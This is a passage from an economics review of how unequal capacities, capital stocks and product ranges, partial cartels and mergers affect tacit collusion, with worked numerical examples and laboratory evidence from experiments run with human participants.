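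In the 1984 paper, the merging firms start out equal and an outside rule divides the market. Such a rule can exaggerate the harm from inequality. For the firms with 100 and 60 units, for example, most of the rise in the threshold came from splitting the buyers evenly.

Compte and colleagues mention a 1994 model by Gertner in which firms can answer a price cut at once, before the cheat has gained much. Even then, unequal capacities could prevent the firms from colluding perfectly.

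### Limits on the severity of a price war

The largest firm's leftover buyers guarantee it some income during a price war, and other things can similarly protect firms of any size. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2009), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint*, studied identical firms whose losses in any one period cannot exceed some limit. The limit might come from a legal minimum price, investors who will not tolerate heavy losses, or the firms' own costs.

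A single harsh period of punishment works as well as a longer punishment if the limit is loose. If the limit is tight, the members can only partly make up for it with a longer price war, because later losses count for less.

Suppose the law forbids prices below 0.30 in the first example, where each of the two firms can serve all 100 buyers. Each firm earns 15 per period during a price war, so it loses 35 per period instead of 50. At a discount factor of 0.6, the war has to last six periods instead of three to deter a firm from undercutting. At a discount factor of 0.55, no war at the legal minimum is long enough to deter it, although the firms could have colluded without the law.

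Something similar happened in Quebec, where the provincial government set a minimum price for petrol. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Gagné and colleagues, which found that price wars became milder but longer, with almost no net effect on average margins.

High costs can also have the opposite effect. When prices collapse, a firm with high unit costs loses more on every sale, so a price war hurts it more. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues suggest that this is one reason collusion is more common in capital-intensive industries, a pattern economists usually attribute to barriers to entry. Their model cannot show whether inequality matters, because all its firms are identical, but it does show that identical firms may also be unable to punish.

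### Unequal capital stocks

Capacity is one of several assets that firms can hold in unequal amounts. Fonseca and Normann (2008) also list product lines, capital and patents, all of which a merger can combine in one firm.

Vasconcelos (2005), in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, studied firms that choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. The firms own different amounts of capital, which lowers the cost of producing an extra unit. No firm has a fixed maximum output, but expanding is expensive for a firm with little capital. Vasconcelos found that a merger hinders collusion if it makes capital holdings more unequal.

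The reason differs from the one in the capacity model. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and a firm with a share *k* of the industry's capital pays q²/(2k) to make *q* units. Three firms hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the capital. They maximize their joint profit by making a third of a unit in total, divided in proportion to capital, and selling at a price of two-thirds. The next table shows how much each firm could raise its profit by secretly choosing its best output, and what it could earn during a punishment in which total output is 0.8 and the price is 0.2.

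| Share of capital | Gain from cheating on the agreement | Profit per unit of capital if it joins the punishment | Profit per unit of capital if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | −0.16 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 10% | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 22% | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The smallest firm is the most tempted to break the agreement, because extra output lowers the price on everything a firm sells, and a small firm sells little. During the punishment, the largest firm is the most tempted to deviate, because it can raise the price substantially by cutting its own output. So collusion gets harder if the smallest firm shrinks or the largest one grows. A 1997 model by Pénard, which Compte and colleagues also cite, combines competition in quantities with actual capacity limits, and inequality also makes collusion between two firms harder in that model.

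Some inequality can instead help collusion when running the cartel is expensive. Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012), in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, add a cost that the cartel's leaders have to pay in full or not at all. A leader has to be large enough for the agreement to repay this cost, while the small firms have to earn enough to stay in, so a medium degree of inequality is best for collusion. Ganslandt and colleagues warn that blocking mergers that would leave firms equal in size may push them into mergers that leave them unequal and carry a higher risk of collusion.

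### Unequal product ranges

In *The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets*, Kühn (2004) has firms differ only in how many brands they own, instead of in capacity. Every brand costs the same to make and is an equally good substitute for every other, and no firm has a limit on output. In the first part of the analysis, all firms charge the same price for all brands in each period, both under the agreement and during price wars.

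A firm that owns one of ten brands can win customers from the other nine by cutting its price, while a firm that owns six can win them from only four. The smallest firm therefore gains most from cheating, in proportion to its size. In a price war, firms are tempted to charge more than the punishment price, and the largest firm gains most from doing so because many of the customers who leave one of its brands move to another that it owns. This limits how low the punishment price can be, since the largest firm must be willing to charge it.

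Kühn shows that the amount of collusion firms can sustain depends only on the largest and smallest firms. If the largest firm acquires brands from a medium-sized one, the firms need more patience to collude at all, and the highest price they can sustain falls. If the smallest firm acquires them instead, both effects reverse. Moving brands from the largest firm to the smallest raises the price most, provided the smallest does not become the new largest.

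Kühn presents these incentives as the opposite of those in the capacity model, where the large firm is tempted to cheat and the small ones cannot punish it. The models do differ, because a small firm's lack of capacity plays no part in Kühn's, but the incentives are not complete opposites. With proportional shares, no firm in the capacity model is more tempted to cheat than another. Compte and colleagues also found that a large firm may be unwilling to punish a small one, and they cite an earlier paper by Kühn and Motta as reaching a similar conclusion for product ranges.

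The brand model also allows intermediate outcomes, which the capacity model rules out. Buyers leave gradually as prices rise, so impatient firms can settle for a lower collusive price, which falls further as the firms become more unequal. Slightly unequal firms earn less in total than equal ones, so firms have little reason to propose a merger that makes them somewhat unequal.

Kühn then let brands have different prices and computed the results numerically for two firms. When the firms were nearly equal, moving brands to one of them still lowered joint profits. But the firm that gained brands raised its price while the other lowered its own, and where collusion was easy the average price could exceed the monopoly price. Once the firms were very unequal, further inequality raised profits, because both were already charging close to what they would charge without an agreement. Kühn warns against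 relying, when modelling unequal firms, on punishments that treat all firms alike. The warning also applies to constant shares, although some general results of the capacity model do not depend on them.

A firm may own so many brands that it cannot take part in collusion, because it always does better by keeping its own prices up and so cannot credibly punish anyone. Very small firms pose the opposite problem, and Kühn finds that the other firms do better by leaving them out of the agreement. Firms that meet in several markets may avoid both problems, since one firm's larger product range in one market can offset the other's larger range elsewhere.

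### Price cuts that rivals cannot see

In all these models, the members see at once who has cheated. In many markets, especially those where businesses sell to other businesses, only the buyer and seller know the real price. Garrod and Olczak extend the Compte, Jenny and Rey model to firms that see only their own prices and sales. In their model, the number of buyers changes unpredictably from period to period, and no firm observes it.

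Suppose the firms with 60, 40 and 30 units face between 100 and 110 buyers, with every number equally likely. When all three charge the same price, buyers divide in proportion to capacity, so the firm with 40 units sells between 30.8 and 33.8. If the smallest firm secretly undercuts, it sells all 30 of its units. The other two share the remaining 70 to 80 buyers, and the firm with 40 units sells between 28 and 32. If that firm sells 31, the cause could therefore be weak demand or a hidden price cut.

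Garrod and Olczak call the upper end of that second range, here 32, the firm's trigger level. It is the most that the firm could sell if a rival had undercut it. For a firm with capacity *k*, it equals

k × (highest demand − s) / (total capacity − s),

where *s* is the smallest firm's capacity. The smallest firm sets the level because its cheating is the hardest to detect. It takes fewer buyers from its rivals, so their sales stay closer to normal. If the firm with 60 units cheated instead, the firm with 40 would sell at most 28.6, which is less than it ever sells under the agreement.

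The firms detect cheating for certain if their sales under the agreement never fall as low as the trigger level. This requires

highest demand − lowest demand < s × (total capacity − lowest demand) / total capacity.

In the example, the right-hand side is 6.9. If the number of buyers varies only from 100 to 106, the firms catch every secret price cut, so they can still collude, with the same threshold of 0.46 as when prices are public.

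With 100 to 110 buyers, the firms cannot be certain whether a rival has undercut them. In Garrod and Olczak's model, they charge the monopoly price until sales fall to their trigger levels, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then return to the monopoly price. They can do this without talking to each other because, when they all charge the same price, either all of them sell more than their trigger levels or none does. A firm that undercuts the rest sells its full capacity and can infer from this that its rivals' sales were low.

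Price wars now occur even though nobody cheats. In the example, sales fall to the trigger level whenever there are 104 buyers or fewer, which happens 40 per cent of the time. The members can work out that weak demand is to blame, because the agreement gives nobody a reason to undercut. But if they did not punish low sales, a firm could cut its price and rely on the others to blame demand. Green and Porter described such price wars in 1984 for equal firms that choose quantities. Tirole's 1988 version for firms that set prices needed periods in which nobody bought anything. Limited capacity removes this need, because a firm that a rival has undercut still makes some sales, as Garrod and Olczak explain in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints* (2014), an earlier version of the same work.

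If *g* is the chance of such a false alarm in a collusive period, the threshold becomes

δ* = L / (L + R) × 1 / (1 − g).

With *g* at 0.4, the threshold for 60-40-30 rises from 0.46 to 0.77. At a discount factor of 0.9, the monopoly price lasts two and a half periods on average, and each price war has to last between four and five periods. If *g* reaches R/(L + R), which is 0.54 here, the firms can't sustain the agreement however patient they are.

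The next table applies Garrod and Olczak's formulas to five ways of dividing 130 units, again with 100 to 110 buyers. The prices are averages over time, and the collusive averages include the periods of price war.

| Capacities | Chance of a false alarm | δ* | Average price with collusion | Average price without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.3, 43.3, 43.3 | 0% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 50, 40, 40 | 11% | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
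| 50, 50, 30 | 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 60, 40, 30 | 40% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 70, 30, 30 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The markets with capacities of 50-40-40 and 50-50-30 have the same largest firm, and with public prices both would have a threshold of 0.38. With hidden prices, false alarms are more frequent in the second market because its smallest firm is smaller, so its threshold is higher and its average collusive price is lower.

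Comparing 60-40-30 with 70-30-30 shows the effect of a bigger largest firm when the smallest firm stays the same size. The change leaves the false alarms unchanged but weakens the price wars, so the threshold rises. The average collusive price stays at 0.84 because firms earn more during each price war but the wars have to last longer to deter cheating, and these two effects cancel exactly.

Frequent price wars can make collusion among firms of equal capacity cheaper for buyers than competition among unequal firms. Suppose the number of buyers varies from 100 to 116. Three equal firms can still collude if their discount factor is at least 0.76, but price wars are so frequent that their price averages 0.74. Firms with 60, 40 and 30 units of capacity cannot collude, but their competitive price averages 0.76. With 70, 30 and 30 units, it averages 0.83. Garrod and Olczak conclude that a competition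 authority may sometimes be right to make the remaining firms equal after a merger, even if this helps them collude. The argument holds only if demand varies widely. With 100 to 110 buyers, the equal firms detect every price cut and charge the full monopoly price.

The model assumes that the smallest firm's rivals cannot serve all the buyers even when demand is at its lowest, which excludes very small firms. It also assumes that a cheating firm serves everyone who comes, up to its capacity, so it cannot hide by selling only a little at the lower price. Garrod and Olczak think the second assumption fits cartels in which senior managers fix the price and the sales staff don't know about it. They report that the main results still hold if cheating firms can limit their sales to some extent, as long as large firms find this harder.

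### How the models compare

In the table, "the agreement" means the collusive price or output, and the fourth column gives the firm that is most reluctant to punish or that limits how harsh the punishment can be.

| Model | Main assumption | Hardest to keep to the agreement | Obstacle to punishment | Does inequality hurt collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compte and colleagues | Unequal capacities, constant shares | All equally, at the best shares | Largest firm | Yes if R < M; can help if capacity is ample |
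| Lambson | Punishments tailored to each firm | Largest, at proportional shares | Largest firm | Yes for large differences; unclear for small ones |
| Davidson and Deneckere | Permanent competition, two firms | Depends on how they split buyers | None is reluctant | Yes |
| Billette de Villemeur and colleagues | Limited losses, identical firms | All equally | The limit on losses | Not covered |
| Vasconcelos | Quantity competition, unequal capital | Smallest | Largest firm | Yes |
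| Ganslandt and colleagues | Leaders pay a fixed cost to run the cartel | Small firms, or leaders if the cost is too high | Not the main issue | A medium degree helps |
| Kühn | Unequal product ranges | Smallest | Largest firm | Yes, except between very unequal firms |
| Garrod and Olczak | Unequal capacities, hidden prices | All equally, but the smallest is hardest to catch | Largest firm | Yes, but buyers may still pay more |

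## Models in which small firms stay outside the cartel

The models so far are about whether every firm in a market can collude. Real cartels often leave some firms out. Napel and Welter (2023) note in *Umbrella Pricing and Cartel Size* that about 60 per cent of the cartels with a known market share in one large dataset did so. If the larger firms can collude without a small one, its inability to punish them may not matter.

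### Selling just below the cartel's price

*Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) lets each firm choose whether to join the cartel. As in the Compte, Jenny and Rey model, firms with unequal capacities sell identical goods and see each other's prices, but here buyers want fewer units as the price rises. No firm can supply the whole market at the monopoly price, and if any one firm disappeared, the rest could still serve everyone willing to buy at a price equal to cost. The last assumption implies that R is at least M, so ordinary competition drives all profits to zero.

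Members share the cartel's sales in proportion to capacity, and if one of them cheats, collusion ends for good. The cartel does not punish outsiders, so each outsider maximizes its profit in each period. It charges slightly less than the cartel and sells everything it can make, since a deeper cut would gain it nothing. The cartel serves the remaining customers. Economists call this umbrella pricing, because the cartel's high price shelters the outsiders. Inderst, Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe, in *Umbrella Effects*, show that outsiders' prices rise whether the outsiders respond strategically to the cartel or take the market price as given.

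Let G be the cartel's total capacity, O the outsiders' capacity, and M the number of units that buyers would want at cost. A member that cheats sells its full capacity once and then earns nothing. If it keeps to the agreement, the fraction of its capacity that it sells is the cartel's sales divided by G. The no-deviation condition therefore becomes

δ ≥ 1 − (cartel's sales) / G.

At a price barely above cost, the cartel sells M − O units, so it can raise the price at all only if

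δ > 1 − (M − O) / G.

If every firm joins the cartel, the right-hand side equals the threshold that Compte and colleagues found for markets where R is at least M. Each firm that stays out raises the right-hand side.

### Which firms join

Bos and Harrington call a cartel stable if no member would earn as much by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining, assuming in both cases that the other members continue to collude.

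One of their examples has eight firms with no production costs. Two firms have 40 units of capacity each, three have 20 and three have 10. At a price of zero, 100 buyers would buy, and one drops out for every 0.01 added to the price, so a monopolist would charge 0.50.

If only the two largest firms collude, the outsiders sell 90 units. The cartel's best price is 0.05, at which it sells 5 units and each member earns 0.125. An outsider with 20 units of capacity earns 1.00, eight times as much as a cartel member with twice its capacity. The table shows what outsiders of different sizes would gain or lose by joining these two firms. The last row shows the case where two of the 20-unit firms have merged.

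| Outsider's capacity | Price if it joins | Its sales if it joins | Profit outside | Profit inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 8.3 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

A firm that joins gets a higher price but has to cut its sales. Both effects favour large firms. The 40-unit firm raises the price fivefold and gives up 79 per cent of its sales, while the 10-unit firm only doubles the price and gives up 89 per cent. With straight-line demand and patient firms, an outsider joins only if its capacity exceeds

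√(G² − (G + O − M)²).

Here that is √(80² − 70²), or about 39 units, so none of the six smaller firms joins.

Bos and Harrington prove that, if firms are patient enough, some group made up of the largest firms is always a stable cartel. Other stable cartels may exist, but a sufficiently small firm belongs to none of them, because by joining it would give up a large part of its sales and hardly affect the price.

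If a 20-unit firm joined the cartel, each large firm's profit would rise from 0.125 to 0.90, so the large firms could offer it a bigger quota and still gain. But it would need at least 44 per cent of the cartel's sales, although it would have only 20 per cent of the capacity. Bos and Harrington doubt that cartels would agree to such quotas, partly because other members might then want to renegotiate theirs.

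The result for small firms also depends on what the others do when one leaves. In a later paper, *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, Bos and Harrington (2014) let the members threaten to disband if anyone stays out. Without antitrust enforcement, a cartel of all the firms is then stable whenever it can sustain a price above cost. The threat is formally credible, but by carrying it out the remaining members would give up profits they could still earn. When an authority is looking for cartels, small firms are again left out, because each extra member makes detection more likely and a very small one raises the price too little to justify the risk.

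A partial cartel can form even when firms have equal capacity. Napel and Welter use the same kind of model, with expected fines, for five firms of equal size. When the firms are very patient, only two of them collude, each earning 0.09 per period, while each outsider earns 1.5. Inequality mainly determines which firms stay out. The size of the cartel is harder to predict, because a cartel of four is also stable in this example if the firms anticipate how others will react to their joining or leaving. Its price is seven times that of the two-firm cartel.

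Courts in the European Union and Canada allow customers of outsiders to claim compensation from the cartel, and courts in the United States are divided. Napel and Welter found that such claims can enlarge the cartel and raise prices. The claims cost small cartels the most, because most of the market buys from outsiders. A small cartel must therefore keep its price low, which gives an outsider less to gain from staying out. In their example, compensation enlarges the cartel from two firms to three and raises the price from 0.50 to 1.14.

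### Mergers of medium-sized firms

In the eight-firm market, suppose two of the 20-unit firms merge. Neither would have joined the cartel alone, but the merged firm has 40 units, just above the 39 it needs. It joins, and the price rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The merging firms' combined profit rises only from 2.00 to 2.08, while the profit of each original cartel member rises from 0.125 to 2.08. The remaining 20-unit outsider now earns 5.00.

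By contrast, a merger between two existing members does not change the price, which depends only on how much capacity the cartel controls. A merger between two very small firms has no effect either if the merged firm is still too small to join. The price can even fall when a member merges with a small outsider. In another of Bos and Harrington's examples, such a merger adds enough capacity to the cartel that a different, larger member no longer finds it worthwhile to stay, and the price drops from 0.10 to 0.05.

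Bos and Harrington simulated 100,000 random markets for each number of firms from five to ten. With six or more firms, the merger that raised the price most on average always combined a medium-sized firm with another medium-sized firm or a small one. With nine firms, a merger of two medium-sized firms raised the price by 0.017 on average, on a scale where the monopoly price is 0.50, while a merger of two large firms did not raise it.

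This is consistent with the finding that mergers involving the largest firm hinder collusion. That finding applies to markets where R is below M, and the simulations exclude mergers that would leave the other firms unable to serve the market.

### One small firm among firms that choose quantities

*Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (Madio and Pignataro, 2022) studies two large firms with unlimited capacity and one small firm with a fixed limit. The firms choose quantities, and if one cheats, they return to competition permanently. Under the agreement, all three sell the same amount unless the small firm cannot make that much.

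With the same demand as above and identical products, their formulas give the following thresholds.

| Small firm's capacity | δ* if all three collude | δ* if only the large firms collude | Who colludes if all are very patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.53 | Large firms, which exclude the small one |
| 16.7 | 0.82 | 0.53 | Large firms, which exclude the small one |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.53 | All three |
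| 25 | 0.57 | 0.53 | Large firms; the small one stays out |
| 28 | 0.57 | 0.78 | Large firms; the small one stays out |
| 30 | 0.57 | Impossible | All three |

As the small firm's capacity grows, collusion among all three firms first gets harder and then easier. Each member's equal share is 16.7 units. A small firm with less capacity than that already sells everything it can make, so it cannot cheat profitably or produce more to punish others. The large firms have to make room for its output, which leaves them with less to lose if the agreement collapses. Beyond 16.7 units, extra capacity stays idle under the agreement but is used in a price war, so it strengthens the punishment. Beyond 25 units, the small firm would not use any more capacity even under competition, so the threshold for collusion stops changing.

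The peak is this high partly because the quotas are equal. At 16.7 units, the small firm would not cheat, so the members could cut its quota and give the difference to the large firms, which are tempted to cheat. With quotas of 14 for the small firm and 18 for each large one, the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.67.

The large firms prefer to exclude the small one if its capacity is below about 18 units. A very small firm would produce at full capacity whether it joined or not, and including it would only make the large firms restrict their own output for its benefit. Exclusion hurts the small firm, which with 10 units earns 4.5 outside the cartel and 5.0 inside. In Bos and Harrington's model, by contrast, existing members want everyone to join because a new member cuts its output.

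If its capacity is above about 21 units, the small firm would rather stay out of the cartel. With 25 units, it earns 9.4 outside and 8.3 inside. The large firms earn 7.0 each if they collude without it, less than the 8.3 they would earn if it joined but more than the 6.3 they would earn by competing. Once the small firm's capacity exceeds about 29 units, the large firms would do better to compete, so the small firm can no longer benefit from their collusion while staying out. This part of the argument requires the small firm to commit to full production before the others choose their quantities. Madio and Pignataro acknowledge that in most cases the large firms organize the cartel.

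### What happens to the largest-firm result

In the quantity model, the two large firms can collude even when all three firms cannot, as happens when the small firm has 16.7 units and δ is 0.6. The two large firms then charge 0.42, compared with 0.50 for a full cartel and 0.28 under competition. The small firm is too weak to help with punishment or to undermine the agreement from outside.

The same is only partly true of the Compte, Jenny and Rey model, where R is below M. In the 60-40-30 market, suppose the smallest firm sells its 30 units just below the cartel's price and the other two share the remaining 70 buyers in proportion to capacity. The largest firm then sells 42 units, could sell 60 by cheating, and would earn 30 in a price war. Its threshold is 18/30, or 0.60, and the 40-unit firm's is the same. In general, the threshold becomes L/G, the largest firm's share of the cartel's capacity.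 Leaving out small firms therefore never makes collusion easier in this model, and an agreement that fails because δ is below L/(L + R) would still fail without them.

A higher discount factor can shrink an agreement that would otherwise include every firm. At a discount factor of 0.50, the 60-40-30 cartel needs all three members, so the smallest firm joins and earns 23 instead of 15 under competition. At 0.65, the other two firms can sustain collusion without the smallest, so it stays out and earns 30. Buyers pay the monopoly price either way. If the capacities are 60, 55 and 5, the smallest firm's membership hardly matters, because the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.50 with it and 0.52 without it.

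All this works only while the outsiders' capacity is small relative to demand. Rearranging Bos and Harrington's condition, a cartel can raise the price above cost only if

O < M − (1 − δ)G.

In the eight-firm market before the merger, the outsiders have 90 units. The limit is 96 units when δ is 0.95 but only 88 when δ is 0.85, so firms with the lower δ are too impatient to collude at all. Even a cartel that survives may raise prices little, because in this market every 10 units of capacity outside it lower its best price by 0.05. *Partial Cartels and Ringleaders* (Bruttel, Rau and Werner, 2025) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment, in which high prices required a cartel of all the firms.

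These models assume that firms outside the cartel cannot expand, though real ones can. Bos and Harrington mention the vitamin B1 cartel, whose share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 per cent in three years as Chinese producers outside it increased their supply.

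## Laboratory experiments with human players

The models rank markets by how patient firms have to be to collude. Nobody can observe that patience in a real industry, and a merger usually changes costs and products along with capacity. Some economists have therefore paid volunteers to act as firms in a simple market, where the experimenter can change capacity alone.

### Four ways to divide the same capacity

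Fonseca and Normann tested the Compte, Jenny and Rey model on 60 participants at Royal Holloway College in London in 2004 and 2005. Each participant ran one firm and set its price in every period. A computer simulated 300 buyers, who would each buy one unit at a price of up to 100. The firms had no production costs. Each market had 402 units of capacity, and the experimenters tested four ways of dividing them among the firms, with six markets for each. Participants kept the same rivals throughout, knew everyone's capacity, and saw all the prices and profits after each period. The game lasted at least 30 periods, and after each period from then on it had a five-sixths chance of continuing.

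The four divisions of capacity can represent stages of a merger case. If two of three 134-unit firms merge, or if the largest and smallest firms in a 160-134-108 market merge, the remaining firms have 268 and 134 units. If a competition authority then makes the merged firm sell capacity to its rival until the two are equal, each has 201.

| Capacities | δ* | Predicted competitive price | Observed price |
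|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 0.33 | 32.00 | 64.69 |
| 160-134-108 | 0.40 | 47.91 | 43.56 |
| 201-201 | 0.50 | 66.00 | 78.44 |
| 268-134 | 0.67 | 83.00 | 73.39 |

The observed prices are averages from period 11 onward, to allow for learning. Fonseca and Normann read a higher δ* as a sign that collusion should be rarer and prices lower. (They state in their proposition that enlarging the largest firm reduces δ*, but by their formula it raises δ*.) Reading δ* this way applies the theory loosely. A five-sixths chance of another period works like a discount factor of 0.83, which is above all four thresholds, so strictly speaking the monopoly price was sustainable in every market.

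With the number of firms held constant, prices were about 12 points lower in unequal markets than in equal ones. This agrees with the collusion model and contradicts the competitive model, which predicts higher prices when the largest firm is bigger. However, duopolies charged about 20 points more than three-firm markets, as the competitive model predicts and contrary to the collusion model, in which duopolies have higher thresholds.

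A merger changes both things at once, so the two effects partly cancel. Moving from 134-134-134 to 268-134 raised prices by about 7 points, which could easily be chance. Moving from 160-134-108 to 268-134 raised the average price far more, from 44 to 73, although the threshold also rises in that case. Splitting the merged market's capacity evenly, 201-201, raised prices by about another 5 points. That fits Compte and colleagues' warning about such remedies, though chance alone would produce a difference like that about one time in twelve.

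The size of inequality's effect on price does not match the change in the threshold δ* either. Inequality raised δ* by only 0.07 among three firms but lowered their average price by 21 points, while among two firms it raised δ* by 0.17 and lowered the average price by 5 points.

### Whether the participants colluded

Prices in the equal markets were above the competitive prediction by 33 points with three firms and 12 points with two. Fonseca and Normann are cautious about calling this collusion. All the firms in a market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never in two periods running. They all charged 100, the obvious price to settle on, only twice. Nearly every price in the equal markets was also one that a rational firm might choose in a one-off contest.

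The competitive model does not describe the participants' behaviour well either. In the 268-134 market, the model predicts that the large firm will charge 100 to its leftover buyers half the time, but participants did so only 11 per cent of the time. About one in six prices in that market was below 62, the lowest price the model allows. In the 160-134-108 market, the three sizes of firm charged almost identical prices, although the model predicts that the largest will charge the most.

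Prices in the unequal markets may have been low partly because participants with large firms did not take advantage of their leftover buyers, which has nothing to do with weak punishment. A failure to collude cannot be the whole explanation, because it should leave prices at the competitive average, and participants' prices averaged 4 and 10 points below that.

Edgeworth cycles are another, simpler explanation for the high prices in equal markets. In these cycles, firms undercut one another until the price is so low that one of them does better to jump back to 100 and serve the leftover buyers, and then the undercutting starts again. This is not collusion, because each firm is only reacting to its rivals' last prices. *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* (Fonseca and Normann, 2013) combined the two equal markets from the first experiment with six new ones, in which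 96 students at Exeter ran equal firms with more or less capacity. Prices tended to move in Edgeworth cycles.

Over a full cycle, the average price is halfway between the lowest price and 100. This gives averages of about 76 in the 201-201 markets and 62 in the 134-134-134 markets, close to the observed 78 and 65. In the 2013 paper's duopolies, both firms charged 100 in only 3 per cent of periods, mostly in a single market where capacity was very tight. In the markets with three firms, all three never charged 100 in the same period.

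However, cycles do not explain the effect of inequality. A larger firm stops undercutting sooner because it has more leftover buyers, so the same calculation gives prices of about 81 for the 268-134 market and 68 for the 160-134-108 market. Both prices are higher than in the corresponding equal markets, but participants charged less in the unequal markets. Of these three explanations, only the collusion model correctly predicts the direction of this effect, but the firms almost never held a common price.

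### Talking among firms with unequal costs

Firms that want to collude have to settle on a price before enforcement matters. The theory specifies how patient firms must be to keep an agreement, but not how they reach one. Earlier experiments found that two firms sometimes settle on a collusive price without talking, while three or more very rarely do. This may be why prices were higher in duopolies than in three-firm markets in Fonseca and Normann's experiment.

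Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, studied how communication helps firms collude in an experiment with 242 students at Chapman University. Some groups could not communicate. In others, each firm could announce a non-binding price before setting its real one. The rest could chat in writing for 60 seconds before every period.

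The unequal firms in this experiment differed in their costs. Each firm in a duopoly could make 102 units, more than the 96 that buyers wanted at the competitive price of 54. Some units cost 10 to make and the rest cost 54. In equal pairs each firm had 12 low-cost units, while in unequal pairs one firm had 18 and the other had 6. The experiment gives evidence on whether unequal firms find it harder to agree, but it doesn't test what happens when small firms are too weak to punish, because either firm could take the whole market from its rival.

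The table gives average prices in periods 21 to 40. The monopoly price was 102. A dash means there were no such groups.

| Firms | No communication | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two unequal | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three equal | 56.3 | 57.7 | – |
| Four equal | – | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Announcements raised prices in both kinds of duopoly, but only equal pairs seemed to use them to coordinate. With announcements, equal pairs charged the same price in 9 of the 20 periods on average, up from 3.5 without communication. Unequal pairs did so in only 2.9 periods, up from 1.8. The increase in unequal pairs' average prices may come from failed attempts to collude, in which one firm raised its price and the other didn't follow.

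Harrington and colleagues explain the difference by what the firms have to agree on. The obvious agreement for equal firms is to charge the same price and split the buyers. Unequal firms may want to divide the buyers unevenly, so they have to coordinate on quantities as well, but players in the experiment could announce only prices.

Chat solved this problem for 10 of the 12 unequal pairs, which reached a stable arrangement. In seven of those pairs, both firms charged the same price, close to the monopoly level, in most periods. Of the other three pairs, one took turns selling at 145, which was too high to be very profitable. Another charged 90 and 82, and the firm with the lower price limited its sales to leave some buyers for its rival. In the third, the firms took turns staying out of the market.

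In the seven pairs with a common price, the firm with more cheap units never made more than half of the sales. This roughly fits the theory if a firm that cheats has to sell nothing for one period. The firm with fewer cheap units loses less from that punishment, so it will stay in the agreement only if it gets slightly more than half of the sales.

### Which firms join a cartel

Talking also lets some firms collude while others stay out. Gomez-Martinez (2017), in *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms*, adapted Bos and Harrington's model of partial cartels and tested it on 176 students at the University of Amsterdam. The market had 120 buyers who would pay up to 10, and prices had to be whole numbers. Every five rounds, each firm decided whether to pay a small fee to chat with the other firms that had paid, and any agreements they made were not binding.

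Half of the markets had six firms. The other half had five, as if firms with 70 and 20 units had merged.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities | 80, 70, 60, 20, 20, 20 | 90, 80, 60, 20, 20 |
| δ* for a cartel of all the firms | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Lowest δ* for a stable partial cartel | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Rounds that cartels lasted, out of 15 | 8.9 | 4.8 |

The largest firm's rivals could serve every buyer both before and after the merger, so R was above M throughout. Compte and colleagues' model therefore predicts that the merger has no effect on collusion, but this prediction changes when firms are free to stay out.

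Suppose the three largest firms collude before the merger. The outsiders sell 60 units just below the cartel's price, and the cartel serves the other 60 buyers. If the 60-unit firm left, the outsiders would have 120 units, enough for every buyer, and the cartel would collapse. The 60-unit firm therefore has a good reason to stay. After the merger, a large firm owns 20 of the units that the outsiders had. If the 60-unit firm now leaves a cartel of the three largest, the outsiders have only 100 units, and the other two members can keep colluding and serve the remaining 20 buyers. The 60-unit firm would earn 540 per round outside the cartel and about 209 inside, so it should leave.

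The participants partly followed this logic. Judging by prices, no cartel included all the firms, although in half of the 64 markets at least two firms charged 10 for a time while others undercut them. Most cartels consisted only of large firms before the merger and combined large and small firms after it. Many cartels after the merger still consisted of the three largest firms, even though the smallest of the three would have done better to leave. No cartel consisted of just the two largest, perhaps because participants thought it unfair that each member would earn about 100 while an outsider earned 540.

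Average prices were about 20 per cent lower after the merger, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In markets where the firms that joined the chat held at least 60 per cent of capacity, the minimum for a profitable cartel, Gomez-Martinez found that prices were more than 30 per cent lower after the merger (p = 0.025). Where too few firms joined, the merger had no detectable effect on prices.

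The stronger result calls for some caution because participants chose whether to join. The markets that reached 60 per cent after the merger may have differed from those that reached it before, in ways unrelated to the merger. However, the cartels' shorter life supports the explanation. They broke down sooner because members did better by leaving, and the punishers had ample capacity in both cases.

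### Unequal power to punish

In a pricing experiment, a large firm can gain more by cheating than a small one, is harder to hurt, and loses more in a price war. Another kind of experiment varies only how much harm a player can do with a given amount spent on punishment.

In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) put participants in groups of four. Each player received some money and chose how much to pay into a common account. Contributions raised the group's total earnings, but each player individually earned more by paying nothing. The players then saw everyone's contribution and could pay to reduce one another's earnings by some multiple of the amount they spent. In two versions of the game every player had the same multiple, and in four others one strong player had a higher multiple than the other three.

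The direction of the effect was not obvious in advance. As Nikiforakis and colleagues point out, a strong player might be able to enforce cooperation alone, which would remove the temptation to leave punishment to others. But with average punishing power held constant, the strong player also faces a weaker threat from the rest of the group. The group then depends on one player, who may not want to enforce cooperation.

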